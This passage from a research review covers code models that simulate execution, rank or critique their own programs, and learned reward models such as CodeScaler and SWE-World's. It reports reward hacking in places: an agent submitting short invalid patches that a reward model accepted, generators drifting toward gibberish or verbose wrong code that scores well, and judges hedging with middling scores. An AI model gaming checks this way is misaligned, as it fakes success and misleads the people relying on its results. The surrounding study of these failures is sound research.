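| CWM as released | 57.7 | 68.6 |
| CWM trained to solve and predict | 80.2 | 86.5 |
| CWM trained only to predict | 85.0 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained to solve and predict | 68.4 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained only to predict | 74.6 | 80.1 |

The released CWM scored 94.3% on CRUXEval but 57.7% on the competitive programs in DMC, which are much harder to simulate. Models trained both to write code and to predict its output scored lower on DMC than models trained only to predict, by about 5 points for CWM and 6 for Qwen2.5-7B.

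Maimon and colleagues conclude that models can reliably simulate their own code, contrary to earlier reports that models cannot detect its flaws. The improvement is large, but the accuracy figures are averages over both correct and incorrect programs. To catch errors, a model has to predict the output of incorrect programs, and its accuracy on those could be lower than the average. The figures are also per test, and each problem has one to four public tests. If errors were independent, a model with 80.2% accuracy would predict all the outputs correctly for a problem with three tests only about 52% of the time.

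### Choosing the program with the most predicted passes

The simplest use of these predictions is best-of-k, with the number of predicted passes on the public tests as each program's score:

$$\text{Best}(S) = \arg\max_{s \in S} \sum_{(in_t,\, out_t) \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[M_{\text{sim}}(s, in_t) = out_t\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of programs, and $T$ is the set of public tests, each with an input $in_t$ and an expected output $out_t$. $M_{\text{sim}}(s, in_t)$ is the output the model predicts for program $s$. The bracket is 1 if this equals the expected output and 0 otherwise. The program simulated above would score 1, because it passes on 3, 1, 2 but not on 5, 5, 4. A version that adds the condition `x != top` to the second branch would score 2, so the model would submit that one. If programs tie for the highest score, the method picks one of them at random.

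Selecting a program by simulation improved results by 2 to 8 points over submitting a single program. It did almost as well as selecting one by running the public tests, and the gap was smaller for CWM than for Qwen2.5-7B.

This helps because models often submit programs that fail the public tests, even though those tests are in the problem statement. On DMC, a single program from Qwen3-32B passed the public tests 56.3% of the time, while at least one of ten passed them on 79.0% of the problems. Selection can therefore find a passing program in some cases where a single attempt would fail. The simulator can also be a separate model from the one that writes the programs. CWM trained only to predict was nearly as good as real execution at choosing among Qwen3-32B's programs.

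With so few public tests, programs often tie on how many they pass, and the count can't be used to choose between two that pass them all. A model could also learn to rank its attempts directly, without predicting any outputs.

### Solve, simulate, then submit or fix

Maimon and colleagues also used simulation to repair programs, in a method they call Self-RLEF. It follows the RLEF loop of Gehring and colleagues but replaces the test results with the model's own predictions. The loop has three steps:

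1. Solve: the model reads the problem and writes a program.
2. Simulate: given only the program and a test input, the model predicts the output. It does this separately for each public test.
3. Submit or fix: given the problem, the program, and each test's input, expected output and predicted output, the model either submits the program or writes a new one. A new program goes back to step 2.

Each step uses a fresh prompt, so the model simulates the program without seeing the problem, the expected output or the reasoning that led to the program. A misreading of the problem is therefore less likely to affect the simulation.

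One published run concerns typing a string when the typist may press Backspace in place of any character. The model's first program didn't account for pressing Backspace when nothing had been typed. The model simulated the program and predicted "NO" for all four cases of the public test, where the expected answers were YES, NO, NO and YES. It used the mismatch to identify the missing case and wrote a new program. It predicted that this one would give the four expected answers, then submitted it.

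In step 3, the researchers trained the model with real outputs as feedback, because its early predictions would have been poor enough to teach it to ignore them. They also tried switching to predicted outputs during training, but preliminary results were no better, so Self-RLEF replaces the execution feedback the model gets during a task only at test time. The reward for solving problems and the recorded runs also came from execution.

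These are the results for CWM, in percent. Pass@1 is the pass rate when each problem gets one submission:

| Method | DMC, pass@1 | DMC, public tests passed | LCB-IO, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM as released | 49.0 | 60.8 | 57.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 60.8 | 74.7 | 61.0 |
| Self-RLEF, simulated feedback | 63.2 | 82.5 | 62.3 |
| The same loop, real execution | 65.3 | 86.1 | 63.8 |

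On DMC, simulated feedback scored 2.4 points above ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.1 below real execution, so it provided a little over half the gain that real execution did. The three methods ranked in the same order on LCB-IO, with smaller differences.

The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is uneven because the model trained that way wrote one program per problem, whereas Self-RLEF could write up to ten and used 3.33 turns on average, not counting the simulations. Choosing the best of ten separate programs by simulation scored higher than repairing one program over up to ten turns. Maimon and colleagues suspect that the model keeps adjusting its first idea when it should try another. İşcan's experiment gives a similar reason for caution, since small models did as well starting over as they did when given a failed program and its test results.

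Maimon and colleagues also compared the first program in each DMC run with the one the model finally submitted:

| First program → submitted program | Public tests | Private tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fail → pass (fixed) | 17.0% | 10.4% |
| Pass → fail (broken) | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Pass → pass | 65.5% | 52.8% |
| Fail → fail | 16.3% | 31.8% |

Adding the rows shows that 57.8% of Self-RLEF's first programs passed the private (hidden) tests, compared with 63.2% of the programs it submitted. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning writes only one program per problem, and 60.8% of those passed. Self-RLEF's first programs were therefore weaker, and 3.0 of the 5.4 points it gained by repairing them only made up for that difference.

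The model broke more programs on the private tests than on the public ones. A revision can pass every public test and still damage behavior that none of them covers. A wrong prediction can also make a correct program look faulty. The private tests are also stricter. Even with real execution, 86.1% of the submissions passed the public tests but only 65.3% passed the private ones, so a perfect simulator of the public tests couldn't close that gap.

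The loop lowered the scores of models without the matching training. Qwen3-32B fell by 10.6 points on DMC, from 44.7% to 34.1%, and by 20.1 points on LCB-IO. The released CWM fell by 4.8 and 7.4 points, despite the recorded runs in its training data. Maimon and colleagues read the transcripts and found wrong predictions and feedback that the models did not use. Yet the share of problems solved at least once in ten runs hardly changed, so the loop seems to have made the models less reliable without removing their ability to find a solution.

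### Where simulation fails

Self-RLEF depends on public tests that come with expected outputs. Without them, the model can still predict what the program prints, but it must decide for itself whether that output is right. Chen, Tao and colleagues found that models often get this wrong when they write their own tests. The private tests also check speed, and a predicted output doesn't show whether a program is too slow.

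Maimon and colleagues identify heavy computation as the main limit. A processor multiplies large numbers or takes logarithms instantly, while a language model has to work through the digits in text and may make mistakes. They also tested only programs that fit in a single file.

Strings are another source of errors. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) had CWM write out full traces and found that strings made up 46% of the CRUXEval outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. CWM was right on all 70 programs that nested five operations on non-string types such as numbers and lists, but only 25% of the time with five nested string operations. Rahmani attributes this to tokenization, the splitting of text into the chunks that a model reads. The same characters can fall into different chunks depending on their neighbors, so the model may miss a separator in the string.

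Rahmani also found that long simulations mostly went wrong when CWM wrote the wrong next line of code. When given the correct lines, CWM still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps.

Newer general-purpose models simulate short runs well but still have trouble with longer ones. Chen, Bucur and colleagues tested seven model settings on 400 cases, mostly solutions to hard competitive programming problems, without tools or code execution. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, predicted the final output correctly 93.0% of the time on the shorter inputs and 77.0% on the longer ones. The longer inputs also changed which branches ran and how large the values became, so length may not be the only cause of the drop. The model predicted the variables correctly in the middle of a loop in 65.5% of cases. With minimum reasoning, its accuracy on the shorter inputs fell to 46.2%.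 These newer models might do better in the Self-RLEF loop than Qwen3-32B did, but the researchers did not test this.

Simulation would save the most time on programs that take hours to run, such as machine-learning experiments. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what such programs would print, and its predictions agreed with the real output 62.8% of the time.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the output

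Maimon and colleagues rewarded only the final output, so a lucky guess could earn +1. *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also rewarded correct predictions of the intermediate steps. The researchers ran each training program in an interpreter, recorded every step, and turned the recording into questions with definite answers, either about which statement would run next or about a variable's value or type. For the program above, one question might be what value `runner` has after the second 5.

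The reward combines the final output with these answers:

$$R = 2\left((1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{steps}}\right)$$

$R_{\text{output}}$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of up to ten questions that the model answers correctly. Tang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so a model earns 1.6 for a correct output with six of ten questions answered correctly, and 0.9 for a wrong output with nine of ten.

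The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives its accuracy in percent after three kinds of training. The last two columns come from REval, a benchmark that asks about the steps of a run:

| Training | CRUXEval output | Next statement | Variable values and types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | 61.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Examples, then reward for outputs (and inputs) only | 83.5 | 51.4 | 67.2 |
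| Examples, then reward for steps as well | 85.6 | 73.0 | 74.5 |

Rewarding only correct output predictions made the model much better at predicting outputs but hardly any better at predicting which statement runs next. This supports the concern that a model can reach the right output without following the program. Wang, Li and Sha (2026) raised the same concern in *StepCodeReasoner* and had their model predict the values that added print statements would show.

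It is less clear that following a program's steps helps the model predict its output. In another run, Tang and colleagues rewarded the model's answers about variables but not about the next statement. The model predicted the next statement with only 54.6% accuracy, yet it scored 84.9% on CRUXEval, almost as high as with the full reward. Part of the jump from 51.4% to 73.0% may come from practice with that kind of question.

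Tang and colleagues then trained the model to write code, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. It averaged 57.1% over several programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when the earlier stage had rewarded only output and input predictions, and 53.9% without an earlier stage. So better simulation can help a model write code after further training. But this training used more execution, for both the step questions and the unit tests, and the finished model didn't simulate and fix its programs in a loop, so ExecVerify improves code generation but doesn't replace test results during a task.

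### Simulating the test runs of a repository

A program written for a coding contest usually prints a short answer that depends only on its code and input, while a command in a repository may load hundreds of files and outside libraries before it fails with a long error message. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) trained models to predict the results of such commands, so that a coding agent could train without an environment for each repository.

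SWE-World simulates code execution but carries out file operations for real. When the agent lists, searches, reads or edits files, the system performs the action in a simple sandbox, which needs none of the repository's dependencies. Using real files keeps the simulator from making them up. When the agent runs a Python script or a test, a language model called the transition model predicts the printed output, error messages and exit code. Once the agent submits its patch, a second language model, the reward model, writes a report predicting the results of the hidden tests and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

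Sun and colleagues trained both simulators on real runs. They had agents work on repository issues in containers and recorded what the commands and tests returned. The transition model had 26,000 training examples and the reward model had 21,000.

The simulators also receive the correct solution to the issue. The transition model's prompt contains this reference patch and an analysis that another model wrote using the patch and the hidden tests. The reward model receives all this and the hidden tests. Neither passes the patch to the agent. This can work in training, where the solution is already known, but a developer with a new bug has no reference patch to give the simulator.

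Sun and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which resolved 6.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked issues from SWE-bench. They trained it to imitate stronger agents' attempts at training issues in the simulated environment, using the 5,700 attempts that passed the reward model and other filters. This raised its resolve rate to 52.0%. Reinforcement learning with both simulators raised it to 55.0%, and using the reward model to choose among eight attempts raised it to 68.2%. Real test runs determined whether each submitted patch resolved its issue.

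Most of the gain came from imitating stronger agents, so the useful comparison is with the same training on attempts made in real containers. With 5,700 attempts from each source, the resolve rate was 52.2% for simulated feedback and 51.4% for real execution, a difference of four issues out of 500. The simulator was evidently good enough for collecting examples to imitate. It also let Sun and colleagues use repositories that are hard to build, and they assembled 16,600 tasks from 3,763 of them.

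Simulated feedback cost more when an agent relied on it to solve the benchmark issues. Sun and colleagues kept the agent the same, MiniMax-M2.1, and changed only the source of its execution feedback:

| Source of execution feedback | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Real execution | 68.4% |
| Trained transition model, 72 billion parameters | 60.2% |
| GLM-4.7, prompted without special training | 59.4% |
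| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted without special training | 56.2% |
| Trained transition model, 32 billion parameters | 55.2% |

The best simulator lost 8.2 points and was less than a point better than a general model that had only a prompt. The experiment did not include an agent with no execution feedback, so it's impossible to tell whether the simulated results helped, or by how much.

The reward model also made many mistakes. With the hidden tests and the reference patch in its prompt, the 72-billion-parameter version matched the real test results on 77.0% of attempts, and 22% of the patches it accepted were wrong.

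Errors in the reward can ruin reinforcement learning. When Sun and colleagues used a reward model that output its verdict without reasoning first, the agent learned within about 20 steps to submit short, invalid patches that the reward model accepted. This didn't happen with the version that reasoned first, and training stayed stable. They did no matching run with real test results as the reward, so the 3-point gain from reinforcement learning can't be compared with the gain from execution feedback.

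The 68.2% calls for the most caution because, as Sun and colleagues describe it, the reward model has the reference patch and the hidden tests in its prompt when it chooses among attempts. Two earlier verifiers that judged the agents' attempts without simulating the tests reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same task, but the comparison favors the reward model because it was given the answer. The reference patch may also have raised the 55.0%. The selection experiment started from that figure and used attempts made with simulated feedback, so the predicted error messages could have passed hints from the patch to the agent.

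Later work has mostly used simulation alongside execution. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained simulators for terminals, software engineering and five other settings, and presented them as an addition to real environments, not as a way to save money. *ANTE* (2026) trained a repository agent to predict the result of an action before carrying it out. The agent resolved 57.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 6.2 points more than a similar agent trained with GRPO but without the predictions.

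Developers can also use simulation to choose which tests to run. *World Models as Execution Simulators for Automated Program Repair* used CWM to predict test outcomes for patches meant to make Python code faster. The predictions agreed with real tests 91.7% of the time and reduced the resources needed to run tests by 72.1%. The false discovery rate was 4.9%, and the paper recommends that developers keep running selected tests.

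## Training a model to rank its own attempts

DuST (Dual Self-Training), the method in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, trains a model to rank its own programs by likely correctness. Yizhu Jiao and colleagues at Apple and the University of Illinois rewarded the model only for its rankings, but it also got better at writing programs.

### One round of test runs

DuST starts with about 10,000 competitive programming problems that come with tests. The model writes 64 programs for each problem, and a harness runs every program once. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests.

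Jiao and colleagues then split each set of 64 programs into groups of four and kept only the groups with at least one correct and one incorrect program. For their main model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, this left about 37,000 groups from 6,900 problems. Three of the four programs were correct in 57% of these groups, two in 25%, and one in 18%.

In the training that follows, the model reads a problem and its four programs, optionally reasons about them, and ranks them from most to least likely to pass. The training code compares this ranking with the stored labels, so no program runs at this stage. Once trained, the model ranks new programs by reading them, and the system submits the top-ranked one. DuST therefore removes execution from selection, but tests still supply every label the model learns from and determine the final scores.

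In their appendix on limitations, Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on the quality of the tests, which may fail a program over formatting even when its algorithm is largely correct. They also note that the problems must be moderately difficult for the model, because a model that nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds produces few mixed groups.

### The reward for a ranking

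The reward is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that the model puts in the right order:

$$R = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{pos}(i) < \text{pos}(j)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs in which program $i$ is correct and program $j$ is incorrect, and $\text{pos}(i)$ is program $i$'s position from the top of the ranking. The bracket is 1 if the correct program ranks higher and 0 otherwise. The formula equals the AUC within one group. A response without a valid ranking gets −1. For each group of programs, GRPO compares eight responses with one another.

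Suppose programs A, B and C are correct, W is wrong, and the model ranks them A, W, B, C. Each correct program is paired with W and should rank above it. Only A does, so the reward is 1/3. The order of A, B and C doesn't matter, because the tests don't distinguish between correct programs.

The system would still have submitted A, a correct program, so a reward based only on the top choice would have given this ranking full marks, the same as a ranking with W in last place. Jiao and colleagues tried such a reward. The model learned to rank about as well as it did with the pairwise reward, but its pass rate with a single program (pass@1) stayed at 65% to 66% instead of climbing to about 68%.

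Ranking also avoids the tied scores that Jiang and colleagues found when judges marked programs one at a time. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with models that scored their own code. In one example, a model gave 12 of its 16 programs 10 out of 10, and the program selected was too slow to pass. When GPT-OSS-20B compared its programs in pairs instead, with no further training, the pass rate of the programs it chose on CodeContests rose from 66.1% to 73.3%.

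### What improved

Jiao and colleagues evaluated DuST mainly on LiveCodeBench v6, which has 131 programming problems published between February and May 2025. The table gives pass rates in percent. In the "new judge" column, the trained model ranks programs written by the original model, and in the last column it both writes and ranks them.

| Model | Pass@1, before | Pass@1, after | Best-of-4, before | Best-of-4, new judge | Best-of-4, after |
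|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 65.4 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 70.4 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 41.1 | 42.5 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.7 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 45.8 | 49.1 | 55.0 | 58.8 | 59.4 |

Best-of-4 improved by 3.9 to 4.4 points and pass@1 by 1.4 to 3.3. On an older set of LiveCodeBench problems, best-of-4 improved by 1.1 to 5.3 points and pass@1 by 0.5 to 3.4. The paper also lists a fifth model, Qwen3-14B, but gives no results for it. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, all of the improvement came from the medium and hard problems, because the model already solved all the easy ones.

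After training, a single program from Qwen3-30B-Thinking was about as likely to be correct as the best of four had been before (68.5% against 68.7%). Qwen3-30B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B also nearly matched their earlier best-of-four results, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking remained six points short.

Training raised Qwen3-30B-Thinking's ranking quality from 70.1 to 76.3, but only about 3.6 of those 6.2 points can be credited to better judgment. The measure is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for correct programs near the top of the list. The trained model scored 73.7 when it ranked the original model's programs. The other 2.6 points appeared when it ranked its own programs instead. This is probably because a group with no correct program scores zero however it is ranked, so a better generator raises the score by itself.

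It's also hard to tell from these results how close the judge comes to replacing tests at selection, because the paper doesn't report the pass rate of a perfect selector or of one that runs the public tests. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) does report a perfect selector's pass rate. It describes a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only to pick a correct program from a list, again with labels from tests. On the paper's LiveCodeBench problems, a single program from the untrained model passed 33.5% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 45.6%, the share of problems on which at least one of eight programs passed. The trained selector reached 36.8%, which is 28% of the way from the first figure to the second. With programs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, it covered only 7% of the distance. These figures show that a selector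 can improve and still fall well short of a perfect one, but they don't carry over to DuST, because the selector was small and an untrained 8-billion-parameter model did better on both sets of programs.

### Why judging might improve writing

The model uses the same weights to rank programs and to write them. Suppose it has to rank two programs meant to find the second-largest distinct number, and only one checks for a repeated maximum. To rank them correctly, it has to take that check into account. Jiao and colleagues suggest that ranking teaches the model features of correct code, such as edge cases and the conditions an algorithm must maintain, and that learning these features makes it less likely to write faulty programs.

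Their comparison with supervised training counts against the simplest version of this idea. They trained the same model to imitate correct rankings by a larger one, Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The trained model's ranking quality rose to 73.6 and its best-of-4 to 70.4%, almost exactly what the GRPO-trained judge achieved on the original model's programs, but its pass@1 stayed at 65.4%. So a model can learn to recognize correct programs about as well as the GRPO-trained judge without getting better at writing them.

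Jiao and colleagues conclude that the improvement carries over to generation because of reinforcement learning. In GRPO the model learns from its own reasoning, while in supervised training it copies another model's. That is plausible, but the two runs differed in other ways too. The learning rate was ten times higher in the supervised run, and imitating another model's text can damage skills that the training data doesn't exercise. Either could have canceled out a gain in generation. Jiao and colleagues concede in the appendix that the mechanism is only partly understood.

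Another possible explanation is that the model checks its own drafts while it reasons. A model that reasons at length often considers a solution, finds a fault and changes it before giving an answer, and better judgment would make these checks more useful. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found evidence for this in mathematics. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models either to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions, with known answers as the reference in both cases. These are the average scores on six benchmarks, in percent:

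| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained only to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 |

The models trained to judge did about as well as those trained to solve, and their answers were shorter. Chen, Wang and colleagues then gave models partial solutions containing planted mistakes and asked the models to continue. Those trained to judge recovered from the mistakes more often. If something similar happens with DuST, a model that doesn't reason at length should benefit less. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, one such model, had the smallest gain in pass@1, but one model is too few to confirm this.

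Jiao and colleagues also compared DuST with training that rewards correct programs directly. All four runs in this table started from Qwen3-30B-Thinking:

| What earned the reward | Programs | Pass@1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking (DuST) | written before training | 68.3 | 72.6 |
| Ranking | written during training | 67.2 | 72.1 |
| Passing the tests | written during training | 67.1 | 71.4 |
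| Both, in alternation | written during training | 66.9 | 71.4 |

They take this as evidence that learning to rank beats learning from test results, because a ranking reward contains more information than a pass or a fail. The middle two rows suggest that the advantage may depend on where the programs come from. When the model wrote its programs during training, rewarding the ranking and rewarding the program gave practically the same pass@1. DuST led only with the programs written in advance, where 64 attempts per problem provide more mixed groups, especially on hard problems.

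### Differences of about one point

Each of the 131 problems is worth 0.76 percentage points, so DuST's lead over direct generation reward, 68.3% to 67.1%, amounts to one or two problems. The gain from 65.4% to 68.5% amounts to about four.

The usual formula for the standard error of a pass rate $p$ on $n$ problems is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives about 4 points for a pass rate of 68% on 131 problems. This overstates the uncertainty here. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains, two models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely than two that answer different ones, because a hard question is hard for both. Averaging repeated answers helps as well, and Jiao and colleagues averaged ten repeats. But they give no error margins for pass@1 and no results from repeated training runs, which could differ from one another even with identical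 settings.

The paper lists the pass@1 of each untrained generator twice, once with the old judge and once with the new one. A judge can't affect this figure, so the two entries should agree, but they are 45.8 and 47.0 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 62.7 and 63.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. Ranking's 1.2-point lead over direct generation reward is no larger than the Qwen discrepancy, so the claim that ranking is better isn't secure.

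The claim that ranking improves generation at all is better supported. Pass@1 rose for all four models on both sets of problems, and for Qwen3-30B-Thinking the gain was well over a point. The size of each gain is less certain. If the second baseline for Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the right one, that model's gain falls from 3.3 points to 2.1.

### Judging and writing in the same training run

Singh and colleagues rewarded one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for writing and judging programs at the same time. The model wrote programs, received a reward if they passed the tests, and then scored the same programs in pairs. Its pass@1 was higher than that of a model rewarded only for its programs, by 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench v5, 2.7 on v6 and 8.7 on CodeContests. Both models produced eight responses per problem, but the jointly trained model used four of them for judging, so it had half as many programs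 to learn from.

Training both skills together gave the model two ways to earn reward without improving. As judge, it could give every program a middling score and never be badly wrong. Singh and colleagues stopped this by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the true value, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. The model could also write empty programs, which are easy to recognize as wrong. To prevent this, they trained the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. The second problem doesn't arise in DuST, because its programs are fixed before training starts.

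In these experiments, training the model to judge newly written programs worked better than training it on programs written in advance, whereas Jiao and colleagues found the opposite. The results may differ because the model in *V1* was also being rewarded for its programs, so it changed faster and the older programs no longer resembled what it wrote.

*Critique-Coder* gives a less encouraging result. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, replaced part of the training problems for Qwen3-4B with a judging task, in which the model read one program and earned a reward for the right verdict, True or False. They varied the share of judging tasks and kept the total amount of data the same:

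| Training | LiveCodeBench v5 | Average of five scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| Writing only | 56.6 | 45.7 |
| 20% judging | 59.0 | 47.2 |
| 50% judging | 56.0 | 46.2 |
| Judging only | 56.6 | 44.5 |

Devoting a small share of training to judging helped, but training only on judging left the model's average score slightly below that of the untrained model. Ruan and colleagues conclude that judging should supplement ordinary training. They suspect that too much of it makes a model better at assessing solutions than at producing them.

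The LiveCodeBench results agree quite well with DuST, since training only on verdicts did as well there as training only on writing. The losses that seem to contradict DuST came from other benchmarks, above all the hard part of BigCodeBench, where the score fell from 20.9% to 17.6%. Jiao and colleagues tested their models only on LiveCodeBench, so DuST might have similar losses elsewhere. The LiveCodeBench figures for *Critique-Coder* are probably somewhat inflated, though, because Ruan and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep.

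The training also differed in ways that would make the judging task less useful. The programs came from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, not from the model being trained. A program counted as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, a threshold meant to allow for tests that timed out, so some programs with real bugs must have been labeled True.

When *Critique-Coder* solves a problem, it writes one program and submits it without judging it, so any benefit from the judging tasks has to appear in that program. Ruan and colleagues also tried using the model's verdicts to choose among programs. The model wrote ten programs per problem and judged each one 64 times without running it, and the system submitted the program with the most True verdicts. This brought no improvement, which they attribute to language models being generally unable to assess their own finished answers. The DuST results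 suggest that this explanation is too pessimistic, since the new judge improved selection for all four models even when the programs stayed the same. The judge may have succeeded because it learned to compare each model's own programs side by side.

### Training a critic to help with repairs

A ranking can identify the best of several programs, but it doesn't show how to fix any of them. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate critic model to write comments that help a generator revise its program. They call the method CTRL. Both models started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and only the critic's weights changed.

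Xie and colleagues train the critic in two stages. In the first, they give it test results to use when it writes its comments. For a program that fails some of its tests, for example, these include an input, the expected output and the actual output. In the second, they remove the test results from the examples and train the critic to write the same comments without them.

In the second stage, the critic writes several comments on one program. The generator revises the program once for each comment, and a harness runs the revisions. The reward for a comment is 1 if its revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the critic from these rewards. This takes far more execution than DuST, because every new comment leads to a new program to test.

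After training, the critic works without execution. It reads the problem and the program, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The loop ends when the verdict is "correct". The results on CodeContests, in percent of all problems, were:

| Feedback to the generator | Pass@1 | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
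| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| CTRL, first stage only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL, both stages | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, five rounds of comments | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

The trained critic, which ran no code, helped as much as an untrained critic that saw the test results. The trained critic fixed more programs but also broke a few, while the untrained one broke none. This compares learned judgment directly with execution feedback, but the comparison is not quite even because only one critic had been trained. A trained critic that also saw test results might have done better than both.

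As in the supervised run of the DuST experiments, the first stage improved the critic's verdicts but not the programs. The verdicts' F1 score, a measure of accuracy averaged here over passing and failing programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6, and the second stage added only half a point. The revised programs were no better than with an untrained critic until the second stage, which rewarded the critic's comments for their effect on the revisions.

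*SCOPE* (2026) combines a reward of this kind with one for resembling a teacher model's comments. The paper's comparisons suggest that each reward offsets a weakness of the other. A critic rewarded only for resembling the teacher may learn to write remarks that sound plausible but don't help, and training on test results alone becomes unstable. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) extends the approach to coding agents, with a small critic that comments on the agent's strategy partway through a task.

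It is less clear how far CTRL's results carry over to other generators and problems. With GPT-4o as the generator, five rounds of the critic's comments raised the pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%, even though the critic was built on a weaker model. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the trained critic (34.1%) than with the untrained one (35.5%). On MBPP+, a set of simpler tasks, none of the critics changed the results much.

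The revised programs also tended to be slower. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator, the share of LiveCodeBench programs that timed out rose from 10.5% to 16.6% after one round of comments, although the pass rate rose from 30.5% to 33.2%. Running the programs would have exposed the slow ones, but the critic had to estimate their speed from the code.

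## Scoring models that replace unit tests on programming problems

A verifier's score is harder to use for training a generator than for choosing among finished programs, because the generator keeps writing new kinds of programs as it trains and will drift toward whatever the verifier overrates. Earlier scoring models for code had done worse than tests as a training reward, but *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou et al., 2026) reports one that did better than tests.

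### How CodeScaler learns to score

CodeScaler is a reward model that reads a problem and a program and returns a single number. Its training labels come from tests. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 programming problems with verified tests, using test results as the reward. Qwen wrote eight programs per problem, and a harness ran them. The researchers discarded the programs from the first 100 of 250 training steps. From the rest, they paired programs that passed every test with programs for the same problem that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs.

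They also added pairs in which the worse program was written for a different problem. Without these, a generator might find one kind of program that scores well on every problem. On held-out data that included such mismatched programs, the extra pairs raised the AUC from 0.911 to 0.990.

Training starts from Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters, and adjusts it so that the better program in each pair scores higher. The loss for one pair is

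$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r(q, c^+) - r(q, c^-)\right)$$

Here $r(q, c)$ is the score of program $c$ for problem $q$, $c^+$ is the better program and $c^-$ the worse one. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the better program scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference, so the scores have no natural zero, which causes problems when they are used as rewards.

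### Keeping the generator from exploiting the score

A program with a syntax error can't run, so it automatically fails its tests. A reward model doesn't run the code, so it may give a high score to broken code that looks plausible. Zhu and colleagues therefore check each response before CodeScaler scores it, and assign a reward of 0 unless the code is in a single block and parses without errors.

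A reward of 0 is no penalty if valid programs can score below it. At the start of training, 32% of the model's attempts had negative scores. A valid program with a score of −2 would earn less than gibberish, and the generator would learn to write gibberish. To prevent this, the researchers transform the score $z$ of every valid program:

$$f(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$$

The result is always above zero. A score of −2 becomes 0.13, while a score of 10.94, the average for correct programs, hardly changes.

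The filter and the transformation also helped the general-purpose model that CodeScaler started from. With that model as the reward on DeepCoder, the generator's average pass rate over four benchmarks was 29.3%, and adding both raised it to about 32.0%. Keeping both but replacing the general-purpose model with CodeScaler raised the pass rate to 38.6%, so the training pairs mattered more. Zhu and colleagues did not test CodeScaler without the filter and the transformation, so it is unclear how much they help a better reward model.

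The CodeScaler paper extended one run from 250 to 650 steps to check whether the generator would learn to fool the scoring model, and tested the generator every 50 steps. CodeScaler's score and the generator's pass rate both rose throughout. If the generator had learned to fool CodeScaler, the score would have kept rising while the pass rate stalled or fell.

CodeScaler's mistakes suggest weaknesses that a generator might eventually exploit. In 347 groups, it gave the highest score to a wrong program. These programs were 28% longer and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords than the correct programs that came first in other groups. Harder problems may explain part of this, since they tend to need longer programs and cause more mistakes. But one published example compares two programs for the same problem, which asks for the fewest swaps of neighboring balls needed to move all the black ones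 to the right. The correct program has 278 characters and no comments, and scored 3.97. The wrong one has 661 characters, many of them in comments, and scored 7.53, although it moves the black balls to the left. A test with just two balls, black then white, would catch the error, because the correct answer is 1 and the wrong program returns 0.

### Whether the score is better than the tests

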